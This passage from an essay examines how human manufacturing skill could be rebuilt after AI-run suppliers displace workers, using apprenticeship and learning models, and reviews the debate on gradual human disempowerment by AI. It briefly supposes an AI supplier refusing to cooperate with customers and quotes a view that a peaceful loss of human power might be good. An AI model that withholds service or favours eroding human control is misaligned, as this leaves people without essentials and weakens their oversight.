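The trade now has to grow back to its old size. Each worker trains two others over four years, and the trainees then teach as well, so the number of skilled people triples in every round:

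$$W_n = W_0 \times 3^n$$

Here $W_0$ is the number of workers at the start and $W_n$ the number after $n$ rounds. The table ignores retirements during the retraining.

| Years without new entrants | Workers left | Rounds needed to pass 10,000 | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5,000 | 1 | 4 years |
| 30 | 2,500 | 2 | 8 years |
| 36 | 1,000 | 3 | 12 years |
| 39 | 250 | 4 | 16 years |
| 40 | 0 | No number is enough | People must rediscover the work |

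Recovery takes longer as the number of teachers falls, but it slows surprisingly little until the last few years. The second group has a twentieth as many workers as the first but needs just 12 more years.

Retirement makes the position after 39 years more precarious than the table suggests. All 250 workers are in their final year, so if they retired on time, nobody would complete the training. If they stayed for one full round and then left, their 500 trainees could continue teaching without them, and the number of trained workers would still pass 10,000 in the fourth round.

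The teaching rate is a guess too. If each worker could train only one other person every four years, the 250 would need six rounds of training, or 24 years. Some trades may allow much larger classes, and others may need one-on-one teaching for more than four years.

A bigger problem is that the 10,000 workers would not all do the same job. Suppose they belong to 100 specialities with 100 people in each. After 39 years, each speciality has an average of 2.5 people left. If ages are distributed randomly across the specialities, about eight of the 100 will have nobody left. The lack of those few skills might then stop production, even though 250 experienced people are available to teach the other skills.

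The illustration also assumes the remaining workers have stayed in practice. If an AI-run supplier had displaced every worker on the first day, the 5,000 still of working age after 20 years would have spent those years doing something else, and might need retraining before they could teach anyone.

Once a speciality has nobody left, tripling the number still gives zero. People would have to work it out again from records, surviving products and trial and error. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, describe this with a model in which people learn faster if they already have some skill. If AI disappears and people do all the work themselves, the model reduces to:

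$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha(H+\varepsilon)(1-H)$$

$H$ is people's skill on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ is how fast they learn through practice. Park and colleagues set $\varepsilon$, people's ability to learn from nothing through education or training, at 0.01. They give the recovery time from zero skill as roughly $1/(\alpha\varepsilon)$, or $100/\alpha$, and describe full dependence on AI as very nearly permanent.

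Their equation implies a faster recovery than the figure of $100/\alpha$ suggests, because that figure reflects how slowly people learn at the very beginning, and learning speeds up as they gain skill. People starting from zero would reach half of full skill after about $4.6/\alpha$, while people who had kept a tenth of their skill would need about $2.1/\alpha$. Losing that last tenth would therefore roughly double the recovery time.

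This holds only if people stop using AI. In the full model, they continue delegating as long as AI does the work better, which keeps their skill near zero. Recovery also depends on $\varepsilon$, because if it were exactly zero, people who had lost all their skill would never regain it. Nobody has measured $\varepsilon$ for an industrial trade.

The model's other numbers are also weak. Park and colleagues estimated how fast skill fades in four fields, using a single measured decline for each. One of these was the disputed drop in detection among the Polish endoscopists. For pilots, they treated a 38 percent failure rate on a test as a 38 percent loss of skill. The model is more useful for showing why the last remaining practitioners matter than for predicting how long recovery would take.

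### If many industries lapse together

Companies that restarted production in the past could buy almost everything else they needed. If AI-run suppliers had displaced people across the economy and then failed, each industry would need supplies from others that had also stopped. A machine-tool maker needs bearings, motors and electronic controls, and the factories that make those need machine tools. People would have to begin with whatever they could make from existing stocks and salvaged parts, then use it to make more complex goods.

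Industries trying to restart would compete for the same teachers. A retired electrician could help restart a steelworks or a power station, but not both at once. Governments would have to decide which products came first, and they might choose badly if nobody understood how the supply chains fitted together.

If AI systems had developed a process that no person had ever used, such as a way of controlling a chemical reaction, people might do better to return to an older product. This would be easier if someone had kept the old drawings and test results, and if customers could manage with something heavier, slower or more expensive.

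People could still use robots and conventional control software to restart production, as long as someone could program and repair them. Many modern processes have always depended on machines, and no worker could position the parts of a computer chip by hand. Restarting production would therefore be a smaller task than replacing every machine with a worker, but it would depend on programmers and maintenance staff as much as on traditional craftsmen.

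### What could make recovery easier

An AI-run supplier's detailed logs could help the people who replaced it. Engineers could search them for the conditions that came before a fault, instead of relying on a retired worker's memory. They could also test a new setting on a simulation of the plant before risking real material.

AI might also be a good teacher. It could give each learner as much attention as an apprentice gets from an experienced worker, and it would not retire. This would remove the shortage of teachers that limits the pace in the illustration above, though learners would still need machines and materials to practise on. There is no evidence yet that AI can teach a whole industrial trade to people who have no human expert to turn to. An AI teacher would also be no use in an outage that disabled it along with the factory.

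In many cases the quickest remedy would be another AI system. If one supplier failed or refused to cooperate, a competitor's system might be able to read the records and run the plant within weeks. Buyers could prepare by using several developers and keeping a copy of a capable model on their own computers. A substitute system would restore production without restoring human skill, so the country would still be vulnerable to a fault that affected all AI systems or a general decision to stop using them.

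People have also built every existing industry once before, with no veterans to teach them and no finished product to copy, so lost skill alone seems unlikely to prevent recovery forever. Recovery could still be slow, because some industries took generations to develop, and their founders could draw on related trades that people were still practising.

The founders of those industries also had customers. A new human producer competing with a working AI-run supplier would start with worse and more expensive goods, and might never sell enough to improve. The case for permanent displacement therefore depends less on whether people could learn than on whether they would have the money, materials and freedom to try. Having these depends on the influence that Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose.

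### Whether people can wait for problems to appear

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes its author calls very rough, questions the need to prepare now. It argues that a sudden AI takeover might leave no time to react, but gradual disempowerment would let people study the problem as it developed. With help from powerful AI, they could then respond much more effectively than they could today.

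This argument is reasonable for production skills. A government can easily count a trade's apprentices and record its workers' ages, so it could see a gap coming decades ahead. In the illustration, people who acted after 20 years needed only four more to recover. But they would have to act while products were still arriving on time and nothing had gone wrong. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that each decision to rely on AI makes acting without it slightly harder, so people may never reach an obvious point at which to stop.

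David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, gives a historical reason for doubt in an interview published by Wilbin. England's aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, and they could see what was happening, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth. Matthew Barnett drew a different lesson from this history in a comment on Kulveit's (2025) forum post about *Gradual Disempowerment*. He pointed out that people don't generally regard the aristocracy's decline as bad, and suggested that a gradual, peaceful loss of human power might also be good from an impartial point of view.

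The decline of the aristocracy is not a close match for the loss of production skills, because aristocrats had never run the workshops that industry replaced, and other people still knew how to make things afterward. It does show that seeing a change coming may not be enough to stop it.

The critic also thinks that handing work to AI could be a very good outcome if the AI is aligned, meaning it reliably acts in the interests of the people it serves. Humans are often selfish and incompetent, so refusing could be a serious mistake. In manufacturing, keeping people in jobs that AI does better would raise prices and might put workers in avoidable danger. He doesn't think society should stop AI from replacing people once there is strong evidence that it can be trusted.

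A commenter on his notes asked whom the AI would be aligned to. The commenter expected a government's AI systems to serve the government as an institution, which might leave its human leaders with little real power. The question is just as important for an AI-run supplier. Even if every AI system worked exactly as intended, one that served its owner could refuse to help a customer. An aligned system could also stop working during a power outage.

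The critic also expected people to live off investments managed by AI. Someone objected that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. A country that could still make its own essentials would, like the worker, have a way to support itself if its investments or foreign suppliers failed.

One of Kulveit's co-authors also raised an objection about competition, arguing that developers who know how to make AI safe may not do so if the safer version performs much worse. Factory owners would face the same choice over keeping people in practice at production, since any firm that paid for it would have higher costs than its rivals. Firms are therefore unlikely to do it on their own, but a government could require it of every firm or pay for it through its own purchases.

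The two sides still disagree widely about how likely the wider danger is. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger thezvi treats gradual disempowerment as the normal result of very advanced AI, even AI aligned to its users and developers. The critic found the best case he could make for the argument more convincing than he had expected. He still guessed that, with alignment solved, the disempowerment of all humans was about a tenth as likely as either a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power among a few people. These are personal judgements, and neither is specifically about manufacturing.

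Keeping a reserve of skilled people would not require settling that dispute. In the example trade, a permanent group of 1,000 workers would need only 25 recruits a year and could grow past 10,000 in 12 years. The workers would have to make real products regularly, so the buyer would need to accept some output that cost more than the AI-run supplier's. In simulations by Park and colleagues, people required to do a fifth of their tasks without AI kept nearly twice as much skill as those with no such requirement.
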